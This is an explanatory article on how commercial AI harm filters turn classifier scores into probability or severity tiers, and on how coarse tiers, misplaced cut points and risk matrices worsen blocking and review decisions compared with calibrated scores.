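# Coarse probability tiers and calibrated risk scores in AI harm filters

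## How does a harm filter arrive at "low", "medium" or "high"?

A harm filter is a classifier that checks the text going into an AI model, or the text the model writes, and can block it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all offer one alongside the models they sell or host. A filter that runs on its own language model is also called a guard model. The deployer, meaning the developer or company that builds a product on the AI model, chooses how strict the filter should be. For example, a homework helper for ten-year-olds and a writing tool for crime novelists need different settings.

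Most filters produce a number, normally between 0 and 1, but the deployer often sees less detail. The Gemini API, which lets outside programs use Google's Gemini models, reports only whether a text has a negligible, low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Other filters report the number, a severity grade for the content, or both. To work out what information a label loses, one has to know what the number measured and at what stage it was converted into the label.

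### From a text to a block

Google's *Safety and content filters*, the manual for the filters on its enterprise cloud platform, includes a sample request that illustrates most of the steps. The request tells the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things someone might say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The model writes the list, and the filter withholds it.

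The classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless, handles the list first. OpenAI trained its filter on real-world data with identifying details removed, expert annotations and targeted synthetic text, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Google's classifier sorts text into four main categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. It checks prompts as well as answers, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, so the filter can block a prompt before the model writes anything.

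The classifier produces a score for each category. The toe-stubbing list gets 0.716 for harassment and less than 0.0001 for each of the other three. The scores need not add up to 1, since one text can be both hateful and dangerous. The manual repeats the same request in another programming language, where the harassment score is 0.00026 and the filter blocks nothing. The filter scores the model's answer, and the model writes a new answer on every run, so it presumably wrote a milder list that time.

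The vendor may then calibrate the scores, because a classifier can put texts in the right order and still score them all too high or too low. Calibrated scores match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the texts that score 0.2 are harmful. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of how language models slip into offensive text, reports that Google's Perspective API, a widely used scorer, was calibrated by isotonic regression. This procedure takes texts that people have already labelled, sorts them by raw score and works out what share was harmful at each level. It then fits a curve through those shares that never falls as the raw score rises. If 30% of the texts with a raw score of 0.6 are harmful, but only 26% of an equally large group at 0.7, the method pools the two groups and gives both 0.28. The texts keep their order, apart from ties, and the scores now match frequencies, at least for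 traffic that resembles the labelled set. The match can fail where the base rate (the share of all traffic that is harmful) is very different. Google calls its 0.716 a "confidence score", which doesn't establish whether about 72 in 100 such texts would be harassment.

The filter then converts the score into a tier, one of a few ordered labels that each cover a range of scores. The vendor normally sets the cut points, the scores at which one tier ends and the next begins. The sample outputs in Google's manual roughly show where they lie. On the probability scale, 0.229 is negligible, 0.716 (the toe-stubbing list) is medium and 0.954 is high. On Google's separate severity scale, 0.285 is low and 0.308 is medium. If the same cut points hold for every category and model version, the four severity tiers are not equal quarters of the scale. If the probability scores were calibrated, "negligible"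 would include some texts with more than a one-in-five chance of being harmful.

The deployer sets the threshold, the lowest score or tier that the filter blocks. In the sample, the deployer blocks anything rated low or above, so the list's medium rating for harassment is enough to block it. With the threshold at high, the list would have gone through. Most people would probably call this a false block, a harmless text that the filter stops, because the list is aimed at the universe, which can't be harassed. The opposite error, a harmful text that gets through, is a miss. A stricter threshold causes fewer misses but more false blocks.

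The final step depends on the product. On Google's platform, the filter removes the answer and returns the code SAFETY instead, and the model gets no feedback. A deployer who receives scores without an automatic block has more options, such as asking the model to try again, logging the text or sending it to a human reviewer.

### Three things that "probability" can mean

A harassment score of 0.716 is supposed to be a probability, but vendors have at least three different definitions of what it is the probability of.

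A filter's score can be the probability that a text breaks a written policy. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text and images for harmful content, works this way. Its policy has a category called "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, and OpenAI's guide to the service, *Moderation*, gives "how to shoplift" as an example. The score is therefore about how to classify the text. Trained annotators using the policy could settle most cases, and when they hesitate, the cause is usually the policy's wording or a lack of context.

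The Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates the share of people who would perceive an online comment as toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that tends to drive people out of a conversation. A score of 0.7 means that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic, according to *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025). The training labels are also shares, so a comment that 6 of 10 annotators tag as toxic is labeled 0.6, according to *Not All Asians are the Same* (2022). The classifier learns to predict that share directly; *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model whose main output is a single value between 0 and 1 for a comment.

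A score of 0.5 can therefore mean two different things. When a classifier applies a written policy, it means that the classifier cannot tell whether the text is a violation. But when the score predicts the share of readers who would flag the text, 0.5 can be a firm prediction that they will split evenly. That share also depends on who is asked. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. Usage is not entirely settled even for Perspective. Google's technical specification of the interface defines the probability score as a "level of confidence in the attribute label", which sounds more like certainty about a classification than a share of readers.

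The remaining meaning is the probability that someone who reads the text will get hurt or hurt someone else. This depends on who the reader is, what they intend, and whether they could have found the same information elsewhere, most of which can't be determined from the text. A polite, accurate recipe for a nerve agent almost certainly breaks any vendor's policy, but few readers would call it rude, and the chance that a given reader will make the agent is tiny. Many strangers would call an insult between friends toxic, even though it causes no harm.

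Vendors can calibrate a score against policy labels or readers' votes, because annotators can supply both. Records of what readers did after reading a text are far harder to get. A filter's "high probability of harm" therefore nearly always refers to how well the text fits a category or how readers would react to it.

### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad the harm would be if the content is harmful. Google defines it similarly for the Gemini filters, as the magnitude of potential harm "should the content be harmful". In Google's examples, friendly insults can have a high probability but low severity, while a medical or historical discussion that mentions violence can have a low probability but high severity.

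Most definitions of risk include both the probability of harm and its severity. The European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as how likely harm is to occur, combined with how severe it would be. Filters do not estimate this probability, which concerns events in the world. The definition also does not specify how to combine probability with severity.

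The usual way is to multiply, and the product is the expected harm:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose one text has a 0.6 probability of being harmful and a severity of 1, and another has a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 100. Their expected harms are 0.6 and 5, so the second text carries about eight times the risk even though it is much less likely to be harmful. This calculation only makes sense if a severity of 100 is a hundred times as bad as a severity of 1. Many severity scales only rank harms. On those scales, level 6 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily three times as bad, so multiplying a probability by 6 gives a figure with no clear meaning.

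Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for developers who use the Gemini API, illustrates the difference between probability and severity with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." Google writes that the first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a deployer might consider the second more severe. The Gemini API blocks on probability, not severity, so a threshold between the two ratings would block the first sentence and allow the second. Google advises developers to test carefully for the level of blocking that suits their product.

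### What the main filters return

The Gemini API has the simplest version of the tier system. For each of five categories (the four above and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around the filters), a deployer can choose to block only content rated high, content rated medium or above, content rated low or above, or nothing. The result includes the category, the probability tier and whether the rating caused a block, but no score. Since Gemini 2.5, these filters have been off unless the deployer turns them on. Google gives the model's "inherent safety" as the reason and recommends changing the setting only if a product consistently needs it. Some protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on, and deployers cannot change them. When an adjustable filter blocks something in the current interface, the request fails with an HTTP 400 (bad request) error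 and a short code that gives the reason, and the program does not receive the blocked text.

Google's enterprise platform, until recently called Vertex AI, also runs Gemini models but returns more information. For each category, it returns a probability score and a severity score, along with one of the four tiers for each. According to Google's manual, both scores are rounded to one decimal place, but the sample outputs run to eight. The default blocking method, named SEVERITY, uses both scales and blocks when either tier reaches the threshold. A deployer can switch to a method that uses probability alone, which is the only method available in the platform's web console.

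Here too the filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, though a list further down the manual still marks "medium and above" as the default. "Off" disables both blocking and ratings, while "block none" still returns the ratings so that deployers can apply their own rules to the scores. Google restricts who can use "block none" on some models. The filter for a given model version stays as it was at release, but Google may change it for the next version.

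Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from several companies through a service called Bedrock, which has two generations of filter. The older one gives every prompt and response a confidence level of none, low, medium or high in each category. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes confidence as likelihood, so a statement rated high for hate is likely to be hateful. The deployer picks a filter strength. At low strength, the filter blocks only high-confidence content, while at high strength it blocks everything rated low or above.

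The newer generation dates from 16 June 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) presents it as a tool for AI agents, which are programs in which a model plans, calls other software and checks the results, often over dozens of steps for one request. Each step carries different risks, so the deployer can run a different check at each. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the checks only return a number, and the deployer's code determines whether to block, retry, continue or call in a human.

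For harmful content and for attacks on the prompt, AWS calls this number a severity score, with possible values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. AWS's *Score definitions* states explicitly that the score measures how strongly the content matches the criteria of the check, not how sure the model is. AWS provides a confidence score only for personal data, where it gives the model's certainty that a name, number or similar item is present. A text that strongly matches the definition of "insults" is still only an insult, so AWS's severity describes how typical or intense a text is within its category, which is not quite the same as how bad the consequences would be.

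Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service rates text from 0 to 7 in categories for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's guide says the levels are meant to reflect "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content", and it gives an example for each level. In the hate category, "I hate cats" is rated 0, "I hate you" is rated 2, and a sentence calling every member of an identity group ugly is rated 4. Deployers can also choose a trimmed scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges each odd level with the even one below it. On that scale, "Some people just need to be slapped" drops from 3 to 2, the same level as a mild defence of physical punishment for children. Images without text can only be rated on the trimmed scale. Neither scale includes a probability with the rating.

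In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running AI products, the levels become words again, namely safe, low, medium and high. The example for medium violence is a text that explains how to kill a stranger without getting caught, which is level 5 on the longer scale. An example for high is a bomb threat against a hospital, which is level 7. The deployer sets the lowest severity to flag, so a threshold of "low" catches the most. Microsoft's table describes this behaviour correctly but labels "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, which appears to be the wrong way round. Someone moving from Bedrock to Azure has another reason to check the setting, because "low" on the older Bedrock filter blocks the least.

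OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a yes-or-no flag for the whole input, plus a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories. In its guide, OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category, and tells deployers to treat it as a signal for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. The endpoint doesn't score severity. The closest it comes is having separate categories for graphic violence, harassment that includes threats, and hate that includes threats.

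The meaning of OpenAI's scores has changed. In May 2024, navba-MSFT, a Microsoft employee who moderates a help forum, told a developer in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* (2024) that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". That September, OpenAI announced a new model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), saying its scores "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies. In its notice to developers, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI said that a threshold chosen for one model should therefore work much the same on later ones. But in its current guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

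A less common design gives a score for each severity level instead of a single label. AssemblyAI, a speech-to-text company, returns three numbers for each kind of sensitive content, one each for low, medium and high severity. AssemblyAI's *How do Content Moderation severity scores work?* describes them as a probability distribution that always adds up to 1. A result of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 means that the content is probably high severity. A deployer who can assign an amount of harm to each level could use these numbers to calculate the average expected harm, which a single tier does not allow.

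| Filter | What the deployer receives | What the scale measures | What decides a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | One of four tiers | Probability that the content is unsafe | Tier threshold; off by default since Gemini 2.5 |
| Gemini on Google's enterprise platform | Two scores, each with one of four tiers | Probability and severity | Tier threshold on either scale, or on probability alone; off by default since Gemini 2.5 |
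| Bedrock, older filters | One of four tiers | Confidence that the content belongs to the category | Filter strength |
| Bedrock, newer checks | One of six values from 0 to 1 | Strength of the match with the category | The deployer's own code |
| Azure AI Content Safety | A level from 0 to 7, or 0, 2, 4 and 6 | Severity of the consequences | Severity threshold |
| OpenAI moderation | Flags, and a score from 0 to 1 | Confidence that the content belongs to the category | The deployer's own code |
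| Perspective API | A score from 0 to 1 | Share of readers who would agree with the label | The deployer's own code |

Perspective will run until 31 December 2026. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with migration. A Perspective threshold of 0.7 stood for seven readers in ten. No other filter in the table has a score with that meaning, so a publisher who used this threshold will have to choose a new one on a different scale.

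## When does a tier lead to a worse blocking decision than a number?

Raising a filter's blocking threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses. A false block might annoy a user or leave a homework question unanswered, while a miss might show a child harmful material. The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, and a deployer who has judged that can calculate the threshold with a little algebra. The same algebra can be used to calculate how much worse the decisions become when the filter uses a tier instead of a score.

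### The best threshold

Let B be the loss from a false block and S the loss from a miss, named for the severity of the harm, which largely determines it. Both losses must be measured in the same unit, though it doesn't have to be money. We assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

Suppose a calibrated score gives a text a probability p of being harmful. If the deployer blocks the text, there is a 1 − p chance that it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. If the deployer lets it through, the expected cost is p × S. Blocking is cheaper when

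p × S > (1 − p) × B

and solving for p gives

p > B / (B + S)

The fraction on the right is the best threshold, t*. If a miss is as bad as a false block, t* is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad (S = 4B), t* falls to 0.2. If a miss is 99 times as bad, t* is 0.01, and the deployer should block even a text that is 98% likely to be harmless.

This result comes from research on cost-sensitive classification, the branch of machine learning that deals with cases where some mistakes are worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form that also allows for the cost of correct decisions. In Elkan's example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

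The formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a deployer doesn't need to know what a miss costs in dollars. The deployer only needs to decide how many harmless texts would be worth blocking to stop one harmful one. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from surgery. If finding one ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, the threshold for operating is 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%.

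S should include only the harm that a block would prevent. Wynants and colleagues estimate that 95 in 100 patients with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, so they set the harm of a miss at 95. But 15 in 100 patients whose cancer is found and treated also die or become severely ill, so the harm from the miss itself is 80. Similarly, if a user can find the same dangerous instructions with a web search, blocking them prevents less harm and S is smaller.

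Using a single threshold also treats every harmful text in a category as equally bad. In Elkan's card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of the payment, so the threshold falls as the amount rises. With Elkan's figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. Harassment ranges from a mild insult to a credible death threat, and a deployer who knows only the probability, whether from a tier or a precise score, has to use one average S for both.

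### When a tier loses nothing

The best argument for tiers is that blocking is a yes-or-no decision. A deployer whose t* is 0.2 will treat a text that scores 0.21 the same as one that scores 0.99. If the vendor happens to have put a cut point at 0.2, the deployer will block the same texts using tiers as it would using scores.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the best threshold for a calibrated model, t*, equals the relative harm of a false alarm, which is B/(B + S) here. A filter with four tiers gives a deployer three cut points, any of which might fall at t*. A cut point elsewhere still leads to the same blocking decisions if no texts score between it and t*.

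### What a misplaced cut point costs

When the cut point c differs from t*, the tier and the score lead to different decisions only for texts that score between the two. If c is too high, the filter lets through texts that it should block. If c is too low, it blocks texts that it should let through. Take a text in the gap when c is too high. Letting it through costs p × S and blocking it would have cost (1 − p) × B, so the loss is

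p × S − (1 − p) × B = (B + S) × (p − t*)

When c is too low, the sign flips. For a whole batch of traffic, then,

loss = (B + S) × the sum of |p − t*| over the texts scored between t* and c

*Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (Kotłowski and Dembczyński, 2015) uses the same measure but scales the two costs to add up to 1, so the loss on each text is its distance from the threshold.

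Suppose a filter's lowest cut point is 0.25 and a deployer considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false block. The filter receives 1,000 texts, each with a 0.05 probability of being harmful, labels them all negligible and lets them through. About 50 are harmful, for a loss of 50 × 99B, or 4,950B, where B is the loss from one false block. Blocking all 1,000 would have stopped about 950 harmless texts, for a loss of 950B. Using the tier therefore increased the deployer's loss by 4,000B, which matches the formula's result of 100B × 0.04 × 1,000.

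The deployer can't fix this by changing the settings. The strictest setting blocks everything rated low or above, but the low tier starts at a probability of 0.25, far above t* = 0.01. The only stricter policy is to block everything, which could easily be worse. Suppose the same product also receives 9,000 texts with a probability of 0.001. Blocking those would cause 8,100B more loss than letting them through, about twice the loss the deployer would avoid by blocking the first 1,000.

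The cut point of 0.25 is hypothetical, because Google doesn't publish the real ones. The sample outputs in its manual suggest that the lowest is above 0.229. If the scores are calibrated, that cut point suits a deployer who thinks a miss is at most about 3.4 times as bad as a false block. A deployer who thinks misses are worse than that needs a lower threshold than the tiers offer. The cut point for "high" is between 0.716 and 0.954. Blocking only high-probability content is the best policy for a deployer who thinks a false block is between 2.5 and 21 times as bad as a miss, depending on where the cut point falls.

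A small mismatch between t* and the cut point causes a much smaller loss. If S is 4B, t* is 0.2. With the cut point still at 0.25 and 1,000 texts spread evenly between the two, the loss is 125B, compared with 4,000B in the first example. The loss is smaller partly because each miss adds less to it and partly because the gap is narrower. When texts are evenly spread, a gap twice as wide contains twice as many texts, and they are on average twice as far from t*, so the loss is four times as large.

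We can check this against real data from the cancer study. Wynants and colleagues report the error rates of a model that predicts ovarian cancer, at several thresholds, in a group where 41% of the women had cancer. The table applies those error rates, and the researchers' estimates of the harm from wrong decisions, to 1,000 such women. The last column counts the women who die or become severely ill because of a wrong decision.

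| Threshold for intervening | Cancers missed | Unneeded interventions | Women severely harmed by a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (the best, given the costs) | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 | 19 |
| 20% | 29 | 118 | 29 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 82 |

Using a threshold of 10% instead of 6% makes almost no difference, and the gap between 18 and 19 is within rounding error. At a threshold of 50%, the harm more than quadruples. So a deployer's cut point only needs to be reasonably close to t*.

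Hospitals may already have this kind of problem. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for traces of round-number rules in patient records. Two standard risk calculators for intensive care use a cut-off of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the records, the risk of death peaks at about 3.5 and then falls, although it would be expected to keep rising with creatinine. Patients with very high levels are also more likely to receive continuous dialysis-type treatment. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that some patients below the cut-off would benefit from the care that sicker patients get. This is an inference from observational data, not a measured effect of the threshold.

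If all misses are equally bad, the texts just below the blocking threshold do the most expected damage, since they are the riskiest ones that still get through. A deployer with scores can sample those texts for human review, but a deployer with only the label "negligible" can't separate them from the thousands of harmless texts that share it.

### Why one vendor's cut points can't suit everyone

A children's tutor and a writing tool for crime novelists could run on the same model with the same filter. If the tutor's filter blocks a harmless question, the child has to rephrase it, but if it misses a harmful one, the child might read instructions for hurting herself. If the company considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false block, the tutor's blocking threshold, t*, is 0.01. Crime novelists often write about murder, so a tool that keeps refusing is useless to them, while one more gory paragraph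 does little harm. If a miss is only a quarter as bad as a false block for the writing tool, its t* is 0.8.

A hospital may need different blocking thresholds for the same question from doctors and from patients. A doctor who asks what dose of a painkiller is lethal may be treating an overdose, so a false block could be dangerous, and the answer is in standard reference books. On the hospital's chatbot for patients, the same question could come from someone who is planning suicide.

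These ratios are made up, but whatever the real ones are, each cut point is optimal for exactly one ratio of S to B. Cut points at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would suit deployers for whom a miss is three times as bad as a false block, equally bad, or a third as bad. The highest would suit the novelists fairly well, but all three would suit the tutor badly. Adding more tiers wouldn't necessarily help, because the number of tiers matters less than where the vendor puts the boundaries. With ten equal tiers, the lowest cut point would still be 0.1, ten times too high for the tutor. Cut points at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 would suit the tutor perfectly with only four tiers, but the novelists would then have nothing close to 0.8.

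Medical statisticians have had a similar argument about risk models. Wynants and colleagues call it a myth that "the threshold is part of the model." They think a universal threshold is often impossible to calculate because costs differ between health systems and change over time. Experts disagree even about the same disease. In 2013, the main American heart associations lowered the risk level at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a US government task force later raised it. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes how people weigh the two errors as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients.

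The vendor doesn't need to know any of these costs to build a good classifier. Kotłowski and Dembczyński prove a bound on the loss that holds for all costs at once, provided that the training method rewards accurate probabilities. The costs affect only the threshold, so a vendor can train one classifier for everybody and let each deployer apply a different threshold to its scores. A vendor that fixes the cut points makes this choice for the deployers without any technical need to do so.

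The vendor's measure of quality can hide the problem. Accuracy, the share of texts a classifier gets right, weights a miss and a false block equally. A vendor who set a cut point to maximise accuracy would therefore be setting it for deployers whose t* is 0.5. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers.

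Flores and colleagues instead recommend measures such as the Brier score, which fewer than 15% of the papers used. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). By a theorem from the 1960s, it equals the expected cost of mistakes across all possible cost ratios, when each deployer sets the threshold to match their own ratio. It therefore measures how well one set of scores serves many different deployers. One objection is that it gives weight to ratios that nobody holds, which Flores and colleagues address with a version that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 0.05 to 0.2.

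### Queues, retries and conversations

Some deployers send doubtful texts to human reviewers instead of blocking them, but reviewers can read only a limited number a day. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that can be made independently from those that share a fixed quota, such as allocating intensive-care beds. Decisions of the second kind require ranking the cases, so whether a text gets reviewed depends on what else has arrived.

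Tiers are a poor guide to which texts to review first, even with well-placed cut points. Imagine that 2,000 texts are rated medium on one day, that their probabilities of being harmful run evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, and that the staff can read 200. With the scores, reviewers would read the texts between 0.70 and 0.75, of which about 145 would be harmful. With only the label, they could not rank the texts, and a random 200 would contain about 100 harmful ones, 45 fewer for the same work. Where severity varies, reviewers should sort by expected harm rather than probability alone, which also requires numbers. Reviewers would find as many harmful texts with the label as with the scores only if they could read everything in the tier, or if their capacity ran out exactly at its boundary.

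A deployer who wants to choose between allowing, blocking, retrying and human review needs three thresholds, each with its own trade-off between errors. A four-tier filter has only three cut points, so all of them have to match the deployer's thresholds.

Tier labels are also hard to combine across messages. Suppose a user sends 20 messages in one conversation, each with a 5% chance of being harmful. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one message is harmful is about 64%. If the lowest tier, "negligible", covers every probability below 0.25, the deployer would see 20 messages marked negligible and have no reason to look at the conversation.

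### What statistics has measured about grouping

Medical researchers often cut a continuous measurement, such as age or blood pressure, into groups before analysing it. Statisticians have advised against this for decades. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, report that splitting a normally distributed measurement at its median makes an analysis 65% as efficient, so a researcher would need about 50% more patients to get the same precision. For an exponential distribution, where most values are low and a few are very high, the efficiency is 48%.

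They also reanalysed a trial of 207 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. A model that kept age and blood bilirubin levels as continuous numbers explained 31% more of the variation in survival than a model that split both at the median.

Using more groups reduces the loss. With four or five, it "can be quite small", according to Altman and Royston (2006) in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*. For *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016) built models on patient records from England and tested them on patients in Scotland. One of their measures was the c-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one with the worse outcome. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For hip fractures, the c-index was 0.89 with continuous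 predictors, 0.86 with four equal groups and 0.79 with two.

Collins and colleagues also used decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to judge a model by the decisions it leads to. It counts the cases that a model correctly finds and subtracts the false alarms multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. At the best threshold, that factor is B/S, so the method weighs the two mistakes as the formula for t* does. For cardiovascular disease, models with continuous predictors found a net 5 to 10 more cases per 1,000 people than models with median splits, without any more unnecessary treatment. Models with four groups found 3 to 7 more, so they recovered over half of the benefit.

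These studies don't show that a filter's tiers lead to worse blocking decisions, because they measure the effect of grouping a model's inputs before it has estimated the risk. A filter groups the output, after the classifier has used all the detail in the text, so the 65% figure doesn't apply to the decision to block a given text. Royston and colleagues themselves recommend keeping the inputs continuous and then dividing the finished risk score into groups, partly because this helps doctors make decisions about therapy. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, also distinguishes between decisions, which require categories, and statistical analysis, which doesn't.

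A tier's coarseness matters when a deployer uses the tier as an input to something else. For example, a company might combine the tier with a user's history to decide whether to suspend an account, or compare two versions of a model to see which writes more harmful text. These are estimation problems, and four groups are not always enough for them. In a cirrhosis trial, the patients who got the drug had, by chance, different bilirubin levels from those who got the placebo. Without correction for this, the drug appeared to cut the death rate by 17%. Correcting with four bilirubin groups raised the estimate to 33%, and using the continuous measurement raised it to about 40%.

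Filters are also likely to lose more than these studies suggest, because the researchers made their groups roughly equal in size, whereas most of a filter's traffic is harmless and nearly all of it presumably falls into the lowest tier. If a new version of a model raised the typical probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.02, it would produce twice as much harmful text, but almost every label could stay the same if the lowest tier extended to 0.25.

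## What has been shown to be wrong with risk matrices?

Engineers, hospitals and governments had to combine probability with severity long before anyone filtered the output of an AI model. Many of them use a risk matrix, which is a table with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. Each cell holds a priority, usually with a colour: green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to monitor and red for risks that require action. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives three to eight bands as typical for each axis. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces this example from MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard:

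| Severity | Improbable | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Marginal | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Critical | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| Catastrophic | Medium | High | High | High | High |

A team lists its hazards, judges how often each will occur and how bad it would be, and reads the priority off the matrix. For example, a hazard rated "occasional" with "marginal" consequences is a medium risk. The team can do this in a meeting without any statistics, and people use matrices in fields ranging from terrorism to road building.

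Much of the criticism goes back to the risk analyst Tony Cox. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he treats risk as probability multiplied by severity, or expected harm, and asks whether a matrix ranks hazards in the same order as that product.

### Why the colours can't match the risks

Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and that risk is their product. A hazard with a probability of 0.2 and a severity of 1 has a risk of 0.2. So does one with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.5. On a graph, all the hazards with a risk of 0.2 form a curve that slopes downwards, because probability has to fall as severity rises to keep the risk the same. The borders between a matrix's cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts through some of the cells, and each of those contains hazards with risks both above and below 0.2. Making the cells smaller reduces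 this problem but can't eliminate it.

Cox therefore set three more modest conditions, which the management blog Eight to Late explains in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*.

The most basic condition is weak consistency, which requires every hazard in a red cell to have a higher risk than every hazard in a green cell. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal risk crosses that edge, and hazards just above the curve on the green side have a higher risk than hazards just below it on the red side. This means a weakly consistent matrix needs at least three colours. A red cell also can't be in the lowest band of either scale. In a matrix with three equal bands on each axis, for example, the cell for low probability and high severity includes a hazard with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.9, for a risk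 of 0.009. The cell where both are low, which is green, includes a hazard with 0.3 for each and a risk of 0.09, ten times as much.

Cox's next condition, betweenness, is that a small increase in probability and severity shouldn't move a hazard straight from green to red. On the graph, any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one has to pass through a cell of another colour. No matrix with two bands on each axis can meet this condition.

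The last condition, consistent colouring, is that equal risks should have the same colour. This is impossible across the whole matrix, so Cox requires it only for red and green cells. A cell should be red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in green cells. The rule for green is the mirror image, and the remaining cells get a colour in between.

From these conditions Cox proves that the lowest band of each scale must be entirely green and that the next band up can't contain any red. With three colours, a 3×3 matrix can then have only one pattern:

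| Probability | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

A 4×4 matrix also has only one colouring that meets the conditions, with four red cells in the corner, and according to Krisper a 5×5 matrix has two. These results are theorems, so they hold for any hazards, as long as the organisation accepts the conditions and defines risk as probability times severity.

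Even this matrix can put hazards in the wrong order. With equal bands, green covers risks from 0 to 0.33, yellow from 0.11 to 0.67 and red from 0.44 to 1. A hazard with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 1 is green. One with a probability and severity of 0.35 is yellow, although its risk is less than half as large. Many safety managers would also hesitate to colour every improbable catastrophe green, and the military standard rates such hazards as medium.

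### Unclear comparisons and reversed ranks

Cox reports that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Unlike the colouring results, this figure depends on the matrix and on how the hazards are distributed. In the 3×3 matrix above, the colours guarantee the order of two hazards only if one is red and the other green. If hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, this is true of about 12% of pairs, compared with 22% in the 4×4 version. If 90% of the hazards are green and 1% are red, it is true of less than 2%. Many other pairs with different colours are also in the right order, but the colours don't guarantee it.

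In *What's right with risk matrices?*, a point-by-point defence, the risk-management practitioner Talbot (2017) replies that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of pairs of hazards. This goes too far, because anyone who knows each hazard's probability and severity can rank every pair. Talbot argues more convincingly that organisations often lack those numbers and rarely need a full ranking. If two risks are both in the top ten, both need attention, and it hardly matters which is third and which is fourth.

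Risk matrices can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in a petroleum engineers' magazine, describes a matrix whose top band covers every loss above $20 million. BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico were around $50 billion, 2,500 times as much, and would get the same rating. Both losses might well deserve a red cell, but a $100 million safeguard that could be a bargain against a $50 billion loss makes no sense against a $20 million one.

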